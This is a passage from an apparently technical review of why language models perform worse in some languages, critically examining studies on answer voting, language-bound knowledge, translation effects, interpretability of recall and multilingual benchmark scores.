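Here D is the distance between the averages of unlimited answers, and *v* is the spread of single answers around their average. Using ten answers instead of one removes nine tenths of the second term, whatever D is. If D is 10 and both spreads are 25, the typical distance falls from 12.2 to 10.2, although the two languages are as far apart as before. Answers to two unrelated questions would also seem to converge. A more informative test would be how close the typical distance comes to the distance between correct answers in different languages. The paper plots that distance as a reference value but does not use it in the estimate.

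The MMLU estimate is better because it compares the model's most frequent option in each version of the question. But a disagreement counts only partially. If the model chooses option A 55% of the time in the source version, but chooses A 45% of the time and prefers B in the target version, the mismatch counts as only 0.10. An average mismatch of 5% therefore means the preferred options differ on at least 5% of the items, and perhaps on many more.

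Both estimates also cover all items, including those that a model gets right or wrong in every language. The gaps on ECLeKTic were between 4 and 13 points. If the model's most likely answer in the target language was wrong on 10% of the questions, those questions alone could produce most of such a gap, even if the variance account fit the other 90%.

The most convincing check uses the 18% of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, which a program can score without embeddings or a model judge. Accuracy in the target languages rose as the team combined more answers, and with ten answers the difference from the source language was no longer significant for three of four models. This supports the variance account, but the subset has only about 70 questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 5.5 points, so the test could easily miss a gap of several points.

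Piratla and colleagues also found that the model's answers agreed across languages more often on questions that it answered steadily in the source language. Their account predicts this, but so does a simpler one, in which the model gives steadier source-language answers about widely reported facts, and those facts are also more likely to appear in other languages.

The paper finds no exception for languages with fewer resources, but its own results suggest one. When both the source and the target were Hebrew or Indonesian, showing five translations lowered GPT-5's overall success from 46.6% to 31.0% and GPT-5-mini's from 26.8% to 14.6%. The subset is small, so these drops are uncertain. The paper also acknowledges that its analysis may hold only for languages well represented in the training text.

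### Votes within one language and across languages

A more direct test compares accuracy before and after a vote in the language of the question. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, using CLIKE, a test of facts about subjects with Wikipedia articles in all the languages tested. They also had the model reason about each question in 13 languages and took a vote on the answers.

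| Method | English | Japanese | Hebrew | Arabic | All 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, reasoning in the question's language | 72.6% | 52.6% | 62.2% | 52.1% | 62.1% |
| Vote on 13 such answers | 70.0% | 53.3% | 54.4% | 50.9% | 61.2% |
| Vote on answers from 13 reasoning languages | 74.1% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 66.2% | 72.3% |

Voting within one language did not help. The answers did vary, since at least one of the 13 was right for 76.1% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. In Japanese, 13 attempts produced at least one right answer for 68.5% of the questions when the model reasoned in Japanese, and for 86.2% when it used 13 languages. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model usually prefers the same answer in every language. (The languages do not all have the same questions, so comparing methods within a language is safer than comparing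 languages.)

A majority vote across languages can fail when a fact is recorded mainly in one language, because wrong answers from the other languages can outnumber the right one. On ECLeKTic, a method that also considered minority answers scored 16.0 points higher than direct answers, slightly more than the 15.3-point gain from a majority vote.

Voting also left large gaps in mathematics, at least for small models. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B answer 250 MGSM problems eight times each in English, Japanese and Chinese. They scored the answers with a program that accepted different number formats. After a majority vote within each language, the gap between English and Japanese was still 17.2 points for Qwen and 23.6 for Llama.

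They then chose among the answers the model had already given in Japanese, favouring those it had also given in English and Chinese. The gaps fell to 12.4 and 10.4 points. So for many problems, the model had sometimes answered correctly in Japanese but had given a wrong answer more often. Some of these problems may have been mistranslated, in which case the most frequent Japanese answer could have been correct for the Japanese text.

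Results for AI agents also suggest that randomness is not the main cause of differences between languages. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared the sequences of steps that agents chose for the same task in different languages. They ran every task twice in each language to measure how well a model agreed with itself. At a temperature of 0.5, four models had an average agreement of 0.70 within a language and 0.60 between languages. At a temperature of zero, agreement within a language rose to 0.84, but agreement between languages was still only 0.61. Reducing randomness therefore widened the gap from 0.10 to 0.23. Even unrelated tasks had an agreement above 0.5, so these scores make the agreement look stronger than it is. They also measure agreement on the choice of steps, not on facts.

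*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, also reports that the gaps it found persisted across repeated answers.

Unstable answers can still account for much of a gap on some tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* separates tasks that an agent fails every time in the target language from those it fails only sometimes, and the occasional failures make up more of the gap. Translation faults caused 59% of the consistent failures, while the model caused 75% of the occasional ones. After weighting the two groups, the paper attributes 55% of Claude 4.7's gap to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the scoring program. Items that a model fails every time are therefore the first to check for translation faults.

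### Knowledge closed off by language

The rival explanation is that models store much of their knowledge separately for each language. If so, a model asked about a fact in a language in which it hasn't stored that fact won't consistently favor the right answer, so taking a vote across repeated answers won't recover it.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by training models from scratch on two languages at a time. They added 2,048 invented facts to the training text, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in varying words. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them elsewhere, and the test did not have to rely on Wikipedia as ECLeKTic does.

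They then estimated how much each appearance of a fact raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about it:

accuracy in A = constant + β<sub>A</sub> × appearances in A + β<sub>B</sub> × appearances in B

The ratio β<sub>B</sub>/β<sub>A</sub> measures how much reading a fact in language B helps a model answer in language A, relative to reading it in A. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. It was 5.9% in a model with seven billion. At 0.9%, a thousand appearances of a fact in Arabic help a model answer in English about as much as nine appearances in English.

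To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Knowledge still did not carry over between the copies, and the estimated ratio was −2.6%, which is zero apart from noise. When the two copies shared half of each token's internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%. So separate tokens are enough to stop knowledge from carrying over, even without differences in grammar, culture or the amount of text. Response variance can't explain this result, because the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options without random sampling.

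These ratios can't be applied directly to the largest models. The models in the experiment were small and trained on far less text, and the researchers kept them from seeing the same document in both English and Arabic. Commercial models are trained on many translations, which could help them connect the languages. The transfer scores above 60% on ECLeKTic also suggest that large models can use many facts outside the source language, unless they had also learned those facts in the target language.

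Both explanations can be true of the same model. It may connect some facts across languages firmly, others weakly and some not at all, and a vote would help only with the weakly connected ones. The results on CLIKE suggest that wrong preferences are much more common than the 90% estimate implies. To measure how common they are in a particular model, one could take the questions it answers correctly by majority vote in the source language and count how often a vote in the target language produces the same answer, a wrong answer or no clear winner.

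## Separating weak comprehension from missing knowledge

A model may fail a question about Greek history in Greek because it misreads the question, lacks the facts, or can recall them only in English. A low score in Greek is consistent with all three, but the remedies differ. A model that misreads Greek needs more Greek text of any kind, while one that lacks the facts needs text about Greek history.

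Two of these effects can also cancel out, for instance if a model reads English better than Greek but learned most of its Greek history from Greek text.

Asking a second kind of question helps to separate weak comprehension from missing knowledge. Chemistry questions require no knowledge of Greece, so a gap between English and Greek in chemistry should mainly reflect how well the model handles the two languages. If English leads by one logit in chemistry but the two languages tie in Greek history, something about the history questions favours Greek by one logit.

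### Three gaps from four abilities

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to 13 languages and about 80 models in June 2026. For each language they used two sets of multiple-choice questions:

- The neutral set consists of the 2,058 culturally neutral questions from Global-MMLU, which the models answered in English and in the local-language translation.
- The cultural set comes from regional benchmarks, such as collections of local examinations. Native speakers picked out the questions that require local knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. The number of questions ranges from 73 in Japanese to 1,000 in Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

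Each prompt was entirely in the language of the question, and prompts for the cultural set began by naming the country. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues left out models that scored 35% or less on any of the sets, because scores close to guessing are weak evidence of a model's ability in either language.

They then fitted a single Rasch model to all the answers. It gives each question one difficulty and each model four abilities per language: neutral and cultural, each in English and in the local language. Three gaps follow from these abilities:

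- global gap = neutral ability in the local language − neutral ability in English
- local gap = cultural ability in the local language − cultural ability in English
- knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

In Chinese, the average global gap was −0.44 logits, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a neutral question correctly in English would have a 39% chance in Chinese. The local gap was +0.48, so a 50% chance on a cultural question in English corresponds to 62% in Chinese. The knowledge gap is 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92 logits in favour of Chinese. Using the local gap alone would give an advantage about half as large.

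The main results cover a representative selection of the models. On neutral questions, English was ahead for every model in every language, by an average of 0.79 logits. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues grouped the languages by how much digital text and other data they have:

| Languages, from fewest to most resources | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
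|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

The English advantage on neutral questions is smaller for languages with more resources, while the knowledge gap shows no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models reach local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weak comprehension hides this advantage. In Telugu and Nepali, the cultural questions alone would suggest the opposite, that the models know local matters better in English.

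Results from four proprietary models support this reading. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had some of the smallest English advantages on neutral questions, a sign that they understood the local languages well. In most of the 13 languages, they also answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English.

Further training in one language seems to improve comprehension more reliably than knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five had a smaller English advantage on neutral questions than general models did. The Greek and Polish models had a larger knowledge gap than general models, but the gap was 0.16 logits smaller for the Persian and Arabic models.

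### How translation inflates the knowledge gap

The subtraction is flawed because the two sets of questions were translated in opposite directions. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the neutral set and the English score on the cultural set.

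Let *p* be the model's general ability in the local language minus its general ability in English, so *p* is negative if it handles English better. Let *k* be the true extra advantage of the local language on cultural questions, and let translation in either direction make a question *t* logits harder. Then

- global gap = *p* − *t*
- local gap = *p* + *k* + *t*
- knowledge gap = (*p* + *k* + *t*) − (*p* − *t*) = *k* + 2*t*

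The estimate is therefore too high by 2*t*, and the English advantage on neutral questions is too large by *t*. The Rasch model can't reveal either error because it assumes that questions are equally difficult in every language, which is the same as assuming *t* is zero.

The size of *t* is uncertain. The figures in the table imply an average knowledge gap of about 0.75 logits, so *t* would have to be about 0.38 to explain all of it. At that value, translation would lower a 50% chance of a right answer to 41%. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that errors in DeepL's translations lowered scores of around 60% by 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 0.18 logits. If *t* were 0.18, translation would account for about half of the average knowledge gap, and the Chinese figure would fall from 0.92 to 0.56.

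Translation errors are only one part of *t*. MMLU's English questions have been public for years, and many of the local examinations are probably online too, so models may have seen both sets in their original languages during training. Any benefit from this exposure would inflate the knowledge gap in the same way as a translation error.

The quality filter should have made *t* smaller. Native speakers rated every English translation of a cultural question as poor, acceptable or good, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the good ones. A "good" rating meant that the translation was faithful and that the English alone was enough to answer the question. The raters found few poor translations, from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali, and the filter probably removed most of the serious errors. It may have worked against the main finding if the questions that were hardest to translate were also the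 most closely tied to the local culture.

But the filter covered only the translations into English. The neutral questions used Global-MMLU's existing translations, which vary in origin and quality. Even a faithful translation may be harder or easier than the original. A model may recognize the name of a Chinese dynasty or a Nepali festival much more readily in its original script than in Latin letters, and a rater who knows both forms would be unlikely to notice the difference in difficulty.

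At least some models seem to have a real local-language advantage. Chinese models had an average knowledge gap of 1.44 logits in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the other models. Models from the United Arab Emirates had a gap of 1.25 in Arabic, compared with 0.65, and French models had 1.05 in French, compared with 0.75. These differences are difficult to explain by translation because all the models answered the same translations, and a *t* that is equal for every model cancels out of the comparisons. The evidence comes from only six Chinese, two Emirati and three French models, though, and two models built for European languages in general showed no such difference.

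Two other problems affect the size of the estimate. The subtraction assumes *p* is the same for both sets, but nearly half the neutral questions are about science, engineering or mathematics. A weakness in Greek may matter more in a physics problem than in a short question about a national holiday. Some cultural sets are also very small. With 73 questions, a single model's local gap has a typical random error of about a quarter of a logit. All the models share the same questions, and an unlucky selection would shift all their results in the same direction, so the 98% does not represent hundreds of independent confirmations.

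Adding neutral questions written in the local language and translated into English would remove the problem. Their gap would be *p* + *t*, so subtracting it from the local gap would leave *k*. This assumes that translation into English lowers scores equally on local and neutral questions, which is a much weaker assumption than that it doesn't lower them at all. Half the difference between the two neutral gaps would also give an estimate of *t*.

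MultiNRC comes close to this design, because translators put both its traditions and its mathematics questions into English. Subtracting Fabbri and colleagues' mathematics gap from the traditions gap leaves the original language ahead by 6.0 points in French, 15.6 in Spanish and 11.1 in Chinese.

This supports the conclusion that *k* is above zero, because subtracting one gap from the other cancels any loss of accuracy common to both kinds of question. The check is rough, since the mathematics questions also require some local knowledge and percentage-point gaps are hard to compare between question sets of different difficulty.

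### Where recall fails inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the point of failure. They compare its activations, the numbers its layers produce, across languages, or alter them to see whether the answer changes.

Some processing in the middle layers is shared across several languages. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and opposition became active each time. They triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models shared more of these features between languages than smaller ones.

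*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found evidence that models also reuse grammatical mechanisms across languages. In tests of four models and 15 languages, it located the activations that control a grammatical phenomenon in one language, then intervened on them while the model processed other languages.

Researchers usually test whether an activation matters by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. *RomanLens* (2025) illustrates this with a model translating "sun" from French into Hindi, into which activations are copied from a run where the model was translating "elephant". If the model now produces the Hindi word for elephant, the copied activations carried the concept but did not determine the output language.

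*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) used patching to find out why Llama 3.1 8B answers some reading questions incorrectly. The researchers took 148 Belebele questions that the model had answered correctly in English and incorrectly in Italian. Each question's passage contains everything needed for the answer, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. They ran each question in Italian again, but replaced the activations near the end of the prompt with those from the English run. At layer 14 of 32, this corrected 68.9% of the answers.

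Part of this effect doesn't come from understanding the passage, because the English activations may already contain the letter of the right option. The control used activations from an unrelated English question whose answer had the same letter. For 41.2% of the 148 questions, only activations from the matching English question corrected the answer. In these cases, the model had probably not represented the Italian text well enough by the middle layers. The test doesn't show whether the model misread a good translation or correctly read a faulty one, because the English activations would correct the answer in either case.

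Recalling a fact involves more steps than answering a question about a passage. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced these steps in Llama 3.2 3B using simple facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in English and five other languages. It used the logit lens, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When the model answered correctly in Japanese, the English answer usually became the top prediction around layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers.

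The model answered only 21.3% of the prompts correctly. Among the errors, 21.7% had the right English answer in the middle layers but the wrong word at the end. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never reached the top. Lu and colleagues tried to repair each kind of failure by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations:

- The translation vector is the average difference between the model's activations when it translates a word and when it recalls a fact. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers that the model turned into correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%.
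- The recall vector is an average of activations from prompts that included five worked examples. Adding it at layer 3 made the right English answer appear more often in the middle layers.

Using both vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. The model had therefore learned many of the facts it failed to give, including some for which no English answer had appeared. The remaining failures could be due to missing facts or misunderstood questions, and the logit lens does not distinguish between them. An English word in the middle layers also doesn't prove that the model works in English. The model may use concepts that belong to no language but lie closest to English words, because most of its training text was English.

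Other studies also locate errors in the last step. In an example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model retrieved "London" but failed to produce the Spanish *Londres*. Training it to answer consistently across languages made the Spanish form overtake the English one in the later layers. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) examined Llama 2 and BLOOM. It instead skipped the final layers and used a linear formula for each language to turn middle-layer activations into an answer. In one example, this recovered the Chinese name for Ottawa.

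A model can share concepts and grammar across languages without sharing facts. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) cites a finding that the number of facts models with seven billion parameters can recall in at least one language is more than three times the number they can recall in the average language. In the training experiments by Gaber and colleagues, facts learned in one language were also of little use in the other. For example, a model can have one concept of a capital city for all languages but connect a particular capital to its country only when the question is in Persian.

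### Misread questions and failed solutions

In mathematics, the corresponding problem is to tell whether a model misread a question or failed to solve it. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divided a reasoning model's work into three stages. The model first understands the question, usually by restating it in English, then reasons in English, and finally replies in the language of the question.

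To remove errors of understanding, they began the model's reasoning with the dataset's English version of the problem. To remove errors in writing the reply, they took the answer directly from the reasoning. They attributed the rest of the gap to reasoning. The following results are for Qwen3-4B on the easiest level of PolyMath, which has 125 mathematics problems per language at each level.

| Language | Unchanged | Answer taken from the reasoning | English version supplied | Both |
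|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| German | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Bengali | 83.2% | 82.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 70.9% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 31.7% | 88.0% | 90.1% |

The Swahili score was 67.2 points below the English one. Supplying the question in English added 58.7 points on its own, and 58.4 points when the answer was already being taken from the reasoning instead of the written reply. The average of these gains, 58.6 points, is the part of the gap due to misunderstanding the question. The same calculation for the written reply gives 2.3 points, which leaves 6.4 points for reasoning. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for about 87% of the gap.

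In German it accounts for only about a fifth of the 8.5-point gap. The "reasoning" part is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it also includes chance and anything else the two changes failed to correct. The German result therefore doesn't mean that Qwen3-4B reasons badly about German problems.

The pattern was similar on harder competition problems, where supplying the English version raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to its unchanged English score of 53.9%. The model could evidently solve most of these problems about as well as in English once it understood them. The larger gpt-oss-20b had less to gain. On the easiest level, its score in an average language rose from 91% to 94% of its score in its best language.

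However, besides removing misunderstandings, the English version could help by matching a problem in the model's training data. It also corrects any faults in the translated question. Peter and colleagues found many such faults in MGSM, which shares problems with the easiest level of PolyMath. Faulty questions can't explain most of the Swahili gap, because GPT-5 solved 95.2% of the Swahili problems in MGSM before any corrections, but they could explain a larger share of the smaller gaps.

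Kang and colleagues also supplied English translations by GPT-4.1, which saw only the question in the other language. The average score over ten languages rose from 81.1% to 89.4%, compared with 91.9% when they supplied the dataset's own English. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on access to the original English. In Telugu, the share was only 60%, either because the Telugu questions had more faults or because GPT-4.1 translated them less well.

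Models also misread questions in languages they handle fairly well. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a problem in which somebody sends two letters to each of several people. A model reasoning in English took this to mean two letters in total, but it reached the right answer when it reasoned in the language of the question. To someone who saw only the final answer, this misreading would look like an arithmetic error.

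### What translation into English repairs

Translating a question into English should help when the model can solve the English version but misreads the original, and it should help most in the languages the model reads worst. Kang and Kim (2026) tested this in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* on the easiest PolyMath problems, again with Qwen3-4B and translations by GPT-4.1.

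| Language | Original question | With English translation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 8.0% | 88.5% | 80.5 |
| Yoruba | 8.5% | 78.4% | 69.9 |
| Swahili | 32.5% | 84.8% | 52.3 |
| Telugu | 66.7% | 81.9% | 15.2 |
| Thai | 83.7% | 90.4% | 6.7 |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 92.8% | 5.9 |
| Arabic | 89.3% | 91.2% | 1.9 |

Qwen3-4B appears almost unable to do school mathematics in Zulu without a translation, but with one it does about as well as in Arabic. This shows how much translation can help a model that reads a language poorly. Qwen3-4B is a small model from 2025, so the gains would be much smaller for the strongest models of late 2026.

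Kang and Kim also trained the model to request a translation only when it was likely to help. It averaged 54.4% across four test sets while translating a fifth of the questions, compared with 44.9% without translation and 55.4% when it translated everything. The original model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure what a question meant, but then gave a confident final answer. Developers can therefore sometimes spot a comprehension problem by reading the reasoning, without running a second test.

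Translation into English is less useful for facts that a model recalls better in another language. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was 36.4% with English translations, about eight points lower than with the original prompts. The paper suggests that translation may lose some of the cultural context. The drop could also occur because models recall the relevant facts better in the local language, as in the mother-tongue effect in MultiLoKo. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the English version is always the translation.

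Translation also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned in English. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model with 572 million parameters that had learned from English text and code, and continued its training on Persian text. They removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 facts, so that whatever the model knew about these subjects in Persian had to come from English.

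The test gave five plausible options for each fact. In Persian, the model chose the correct one for 32.4% of the facts, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on the full Persian text and 26.0% for the original English model. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference, so the lower score came from the missing facts, not from having less Persian text.

When the model got a fact about an internationally known subject right in English, it also got it right in Persian 41.5% of the time. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, the figure was 25.0%, but this is very uncertain because it rests on only about 24 facts. There were so few because the model got only 21.1% of the Persian-related facts right in English, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 60.6% of the international ones. Translating a question about a Persian poet into English would therefore leave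 this model guessing. The typical Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English training text, while the typical international one appeared about 196,000 times.

Translating the question also doesn't fix the last step of recall, because the English answer still has to be translated back into the original language. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B itself translated the question, answered it in English and translated the answer back. This gave lower accuracy than adding the two vectors, perhaps because each step can introduce an error.

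When translation does not help, supplying the relevant passage is a useful next test. In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected facts that appear in the opening sections of Cantonese and Bavarian Wikipedia articles but not in those of the Mandarin and German versions. They wrote 294 questions in Mandarin and 178 in German, and tested six open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models mostly failed without the passage and did much better when given it. Translating the passage into Mandarin or German improved the results further.

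The models could therefore understand the questions but lacked access to the facts. It is less certain that they had never learned those facts. For roughly a third of the questions about Cantonese articles and over 40% of those about Bavarian ones, the answer appeared further down in the Mandarin or German article. Pei and colleagues also asked the questions only in Mandarin and German, so a model might have recalled some of the facts if asked in Cantonese or Bavarian.

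## Which languages and abilities still show gaps

In late 2026, the strongest models answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. But in a reading test from August 2026, giving four recent models an article in Fon, a language of Benin, barely improved their answers. The size of the remaining gap depends on the model, the language and the task.

### Exam questions in the developers' own tests

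Developers usually report multilingual ability as scores on translations of MMLU. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives Global-MMLU scores in English and 14 other languages. The models were tested without worked examples and at the highest reasoning effort setting. The table shows part of the version online in November 2026, with scores as percentages of each model's English score.

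| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The page does not give the English scores, but they cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between English and Yoruba is at most 1.5 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and 13 points for Haiku 5.5. Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score can make a deficit look small. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the English questions correctly, it would answer 78.3% correctly in Yoruba and make more than twice as many errors as in English.

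The scores leave out questions that went unanswered or that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked. These make up at most 1.7% of the questions for any one score. The omissions hardly matter for Haiku 5.5, but 1.7% is larger than any of Fable 5.2's gaps. In the worst case, with 1.7% of questions missing in Yoruba and none in English, counting the missing questions as wrong would lower Fable 5.2's Yoruba figure from 98.5% to 96.8%.

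All four models answered the same Yoruba questions, so a generally harder Yoruba version can't explain why Haiku 5.5 loses so much more than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's score also suggests that few of the Yoruba questions are too badly translated to answer. (A strong model can guess what a clumsy question means, though, and the translations have been public since 2024, so the models may have seen some of them in training.)

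An older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, online in June 2026, reported that the best of the earlier Claude models reached 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba and the weakest reached 52.7%. Much of the improvement since then is probably real, but Anthropic has also switched from professional translations published by OpenAI to Global-MMLU, which is partly machine-translated. The switch could account for some of the improvement in Yoruba, where Singh and colleagues found higher scores on machine translations.

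OpenAI had professionals translate MMLU into the same 14 languages. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5.2's scores on these translations as of December 2025. GPT-5.2 answered 91.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 88.0% in Swahili and 80.8% in Yoruba. The gap between Spanish and Yoruba is 10.5 percentage points, or 0.9 logits. Scores in the other 11 languages ranged from 88.9% to 91.0%. The card gives no English score, so it only allows comparisons among the other languages. GPT-5 had scored 80.6% in Yoruba, so GPT-5.2 barely improved in that language.

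Some documents have no such table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, has no section on multilingual performance. Google DeepMind gives only one average per model for Gemma 4, its family of open-weight models from April 2026. The 31-billion-parameter version averages 88.4% on OpenAI's translations. An average can hide a weak score in one language. For example, raising GPT-5.2's Yoruba score to 90% would add only 0.7 points to its average of 89.4%.

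### Reading an article in another language

Exam questions are short, and a model can answer many of them by recognising a few technical terms. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (August 2026) tested how well five models understood whole articles. The 150 articles, in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, came from the Watch Tower Society, the Jehovah's Witnesses' publisher, whose material is professionally translated. The questions, expected answers and replies were always in English, so only the language of the article changed.

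The study scored each reply with token F1, which measures how much its words overlap with those of the expected answer, with 1 meaning identical wording. On the main set of questions, which require inference or interpretation, the five models averaged 0.456 with the English articles and 0.077 less with the other 16 languages, leaving out Portuguese. The table shows each model's loss relative to English and how much remains after subtracting its loss in Portuguese.

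| Model | Average loss relative to English | Average loss relative to Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 | 0.022 |

The loss in Portuguese was 0.061, about four fifths of the average for the other languages. Recent models are unlikely to understand Portuguese that badly, so part of the loss probably comes from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can reuse its wording, which the expected answer is likely to share. A model that reads the Portuguese version has to choose its own English words, and it loses marks if it writes "big" where the expected answer has "large".

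The results for different kinds of question fit this explanation, since shared wording should help most when the answer is in the text. The loss was 0.242 on questions whose answers came almost directly from the text, and only 0.044 on questions about the purpose of the whole article. On the simplest questions, which the study marked as right or wrong, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. These figures are not all on the same scale.

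The scoring does not explain all of the loss, since the study also found a loss with other automatic measures. In a separate test, people compared pairs of replies by the same model to the same question, with each reply based on articles in a different language. They preferred the reply based on articles in the language with more digital resources in 85 of 138 clear decisions.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest loss and the highest English score, 0.489. This would happen if it stayed closer to the wording of the English articles than the other models did. Its average in the other languages was about 0.39, slightly above the 0.38 average for all five models, so its large loss is not a good reason to reject it for those languages.

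Subtracting the Portuguese loss removes the effect of wording if that effect is about the same in every language. What remains is concentrated in a few languages:

- Ayacucho Quechua: 0.059 below Portuguese
- Aymara: 0.048 below
- Fon: 0.043 below
- Swahili: 0.016 above

To see how much the articles helped, the study also asked four of the models 36 questions without any article. They averaged 0.285, using general knowledge and cues in the questions. Adding the English article raised this by 0.147 and the Portuguese one by 0.087, but the gains were only 0.026 for Aymara, 0.016 for Quechua and 0.006 for Fon. The gain in Fon was about 96% smaller than in English. The sample is small and the two runs used slightly different settings, but the difference between Fon and Portuguese is large.

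These losses also occur outside religious articles. Three of the models also answered questions about texts from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations on general subjects. Fon, Aymara and Quechua again had the largest losses, from 0.24 to 0.30, and the languages ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.79).

The models' familiarity with the articles may even have made the losses look smaller. The average loss was 0.076 for articles published before a model's training data ended and 0.086 for later ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

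### Translating into a language and back

All the replies in the reading test were in English, so it could not show how well the models write in other languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, tested this in April 2026 without needing reference translations. Their test, LiT, has 200 English passages, including research abstracts, slang and texts whose meaning depends on politeness or on what the speaker leaves unsaid. It works in three steps:

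1. A model translates a passage from English into another language, or through several languages in turn.
2. The same model translates the result back into English.
3. A second model compares this text with the original, marks additions, omissions and changes of meaning, and gives a score. Scores above 80 generally mean that a translation is fit for use.

The best open-weight models scored above 88 on sequences of well-resourced languages and below 50 on sequences of low-resource languages. The second model compares two English texts, so unlike the judges Zhou and colleagues tested, it can't favour one language over another.

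A low score still has several possible causes. A model may write bad Yoruba, or it may write good Yoruba and then misread it when translating it back. Errors also accumulate when a text passes through several languages, so a score below 50 does not describe the quality of a single translation. A high score can also mislead, because a model might write odd Yoruba that only it can decode. Skorobogat and colleagues examined whether models would repair bad text when translating it back. When told to translate faithfully, the models reproduced awkward phrases.

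Skorobogat and colleagues also argue that common multilingual tests mostly measure something other than language skill. They ranked six models on MT-AIME24, a translated set of competition maths problems, and on the exam questions in INCLUDE. They compared these rankings with results on English tests of the same skills and with ratings from LMArena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous replies. The table gives the rank correlations.

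| Test | With an English test of the same skill | With user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| LiT | not compared | 0.94 |

Researchers also sorted one large Qwen model's errors by cause. In French, Russian and Thai, all of its errors on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the problem. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of its errors on INCLUDE were factual.

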